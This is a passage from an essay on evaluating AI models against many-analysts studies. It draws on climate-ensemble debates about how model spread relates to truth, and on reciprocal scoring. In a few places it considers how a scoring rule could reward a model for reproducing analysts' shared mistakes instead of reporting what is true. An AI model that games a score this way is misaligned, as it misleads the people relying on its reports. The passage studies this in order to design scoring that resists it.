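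The choice makes a big difference. In a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, Annan applied both views to the same climate models' estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The truth-centred view gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.4°C, and the exchangeable view gave 2.1 to 4.4°C.

If the 29 red-card estimates were independent and each was as likely to be too high as too low, the interval from the 10th to the 20th estimate, 1.25 to 1.38, would contain the correct odds ratio 94% of the time. If the correct value were instead like a thirtieth team's estimate, even the full range, 0.89 to 2.93, would contain it only 93% of the time.

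Annan and Hargreaves report that climate models' errors are positively correlated and that the ensemble average stays biased however many models one adds. This contradicts the truth-centred view, in which the average of enough models would be almost perfect without anyone learning anything new about the climate. The exchangeable view, which treats the truth as another draw from the same distribution as the models, did better. When Annan and Hargreaves ranked observed temperature, rainfall and air pressure among the models' results, the rank histograms were nearly flat and slightly domed, so the ensemble was, if anything, a little too wide. Annan adds that this doesn't show that the predictions for the future are good.

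Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argue instead that the spread probably understates the real uncertainty because the models resemble one another and share defects. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, find neither view satisfactory, since the exchangeable one ignores the differences between any computer model and the Earth. They assume that the gap between the truth and the ensemble's centre has a standard deviation of $\kappa$ times the models' spread, with $\kappa$ at least 1. At $\kappa=1$ the truth is exchangeable with the models, and larger values allow for errors common to all of them. No data can determine the gap for a future climate, so the researcher has to choose $\kappa$.

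For analysts, the truth-centred view is the least plausible, since they share data as well as habits. Even the exchangeable view needs testing, because the sampling error that analysts share can be several times their spread in a small study and a small fraction of that spread in a large study with many coding errors. Climate scientists can test it by ranking past observations among their models' results, but an evaluator of many-analysts studies usually has no comparable observations to rank.

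### Screening the analyses

Removing invalid analyses before scoring works for mistakes that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the answer, such as a reversed code or a decline of more than 100%, but less well for a mistake that most analysts share. In the example with duplicated records, suppose reviewers catch three quarters of the analyses that missed the duplicates and wrongly reject 5% of the others. The mistaken value still accounts for 51% of the remaining estimates. If the reviewers come from the same population as the analysts, most of them would overlook the duplicates too, and might reject the correct analyses for discarding data.

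Weighting the estimates by quality is a milder form of screening, and climate scientists have found it risky. Sansom and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weights which misjudge the skill of climate models can give less reliable projections than equal weights. Annan and Hargreaves point out that giving less weight to models that resemble one another penalizes those that agree because they are all accurate, and shifts weight to worse ones. An evaluator who screens analyses should at least fix the criteria in advance and apply them without seeing the estimates.

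### Asking for two reports

The evaluator can also ask the model for two distributions, one for the analysts' estimates and one for the true quantity. In the example, the model would put 80% on 2 in the first and 100% on 1 in the second. The difference would alert readers to a suspected mistake shared by analysts, which a single range would hide. Because the first distribution describes only the analysts' estimates, training on it also doesn't directly reward false statements about the effect.

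Scoring the second report is harder, because the true value is usually unknown. Experiments with human forecasters offer some hope that other people's predictions can stand in for it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. This group was as accurate about the real outcomes as forecasters rewarded by a proper score for predicting those outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

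This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that predicts analysts. The forecasters were guessing the answers of people who were also trying to match one another, so a forecaster who had spotted a trap could hope that the others had too. The analysts in a many-analysts study aren't trying to match anyone, so if they are likely to fall into the trap, a model can expect a better score for predicting their mistaken estimates. One could instead reward several models for predicting one another's reports about the truth, but models from the same family would probably agree on the same mistakes.

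An evaluator can score the second report more soundly by mixing in questions whose answers the evaluator knows. If the model can't tell which questions these are, its best choice on every question is to report honestly what it believes is true. When one question in ten has a known answer, the expected penalty for a dishonest report is only a tenth as large as it would be if all the answers were known, but the best report stays the same.

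### Data with a known answer

Simulated data can supply such questions. The evaluator chooses the true effect, generates a dataset that contains it, and has independent analysts estimate it. The evaluator can then score the model's first report against the analysts' estimates and its second against the true effect. Over many datasets, the evaluator can also rank the true effect among the analysts' estimates, as climate scientists do with observations. If the true effect were exchangeable with 29 estimates, it would fall outside their range in one dataset out of 15. If the analysts' shared error had twice the standard deviation of their individual deviations, this would happen in about a third of datasets.

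As with a study's centre, the number of datasets matters more than the number of analysts. With 20 datasets and normal errors, the evaluator can estimate the standard deviation of the shared error to within about 16% (one standard error). That would be precise enough to show whether the analysts' spread badly understates the distance to the truth, and it would let the evaluator measure $\kappa$ instead of guessing it. AI analysts could do the work cheaply, but the result would describe their shared errors, not those of human analysts.

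A simulation contains only the difficulties somebody thought to include. The evaluator can hide duplicated records or an unrecorded cause in the data, but has to decide how often these problems occur, and the measured shared error depends on that decision. The error rates needed to correct a score would have the same limitation. Good performance on simulated data is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise particular traps, but weaker evidence that it is right about referees.

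### When no single estimate is correct

All of this assumes that there is a correct value. When the data and the question leave several methods equally defensible, the remedies have no such value to aim for, and the full set of analysts' estimates is a better target than any single estimate. Scoring a model against the value the evaluator prefers would then reward it for sharing that preference. Part of the spread may come from different interpretations of the question, but if each interpretation is reasonable, a reader needs to know about those too.

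*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a similar argument about climate policy. Researchers have been unable to identify a single best climate model from the historical record, and they have not resolved how to combine the models into one projected path. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio therefore propose keeping several credible models and choosing policies while recognizing that any of those models may be correct.

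This supports keeping the whole set of estimates, but not necessarily weighting each result by the number of analysts who obtained it. If 25 of 29 analysts use one defensible method and four use another, the CRPS rewards a model for giving the second method's result a probability of 14%. That is the right probability for predicting the next analyst's result, but it isn't the probability that the second method is correct. If both methods are equally defensible, the first may be more popular only because of what universities teach. A reader who has to make a decision may care more that both results are possible than about how many analysts obtained each. An evaluator could therefore also ask the model to list the defensible methods and their results, and reviewers could check the list for omissions.

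For other purposes, the count is what matters. A journal editor deciding whether to commission a second analysis, or an ice service deciding which areas a second analyst should chart, wants to know how likely another expert is to give a different answer. A model that predicts this well is useful to them even if every expert is wrong.
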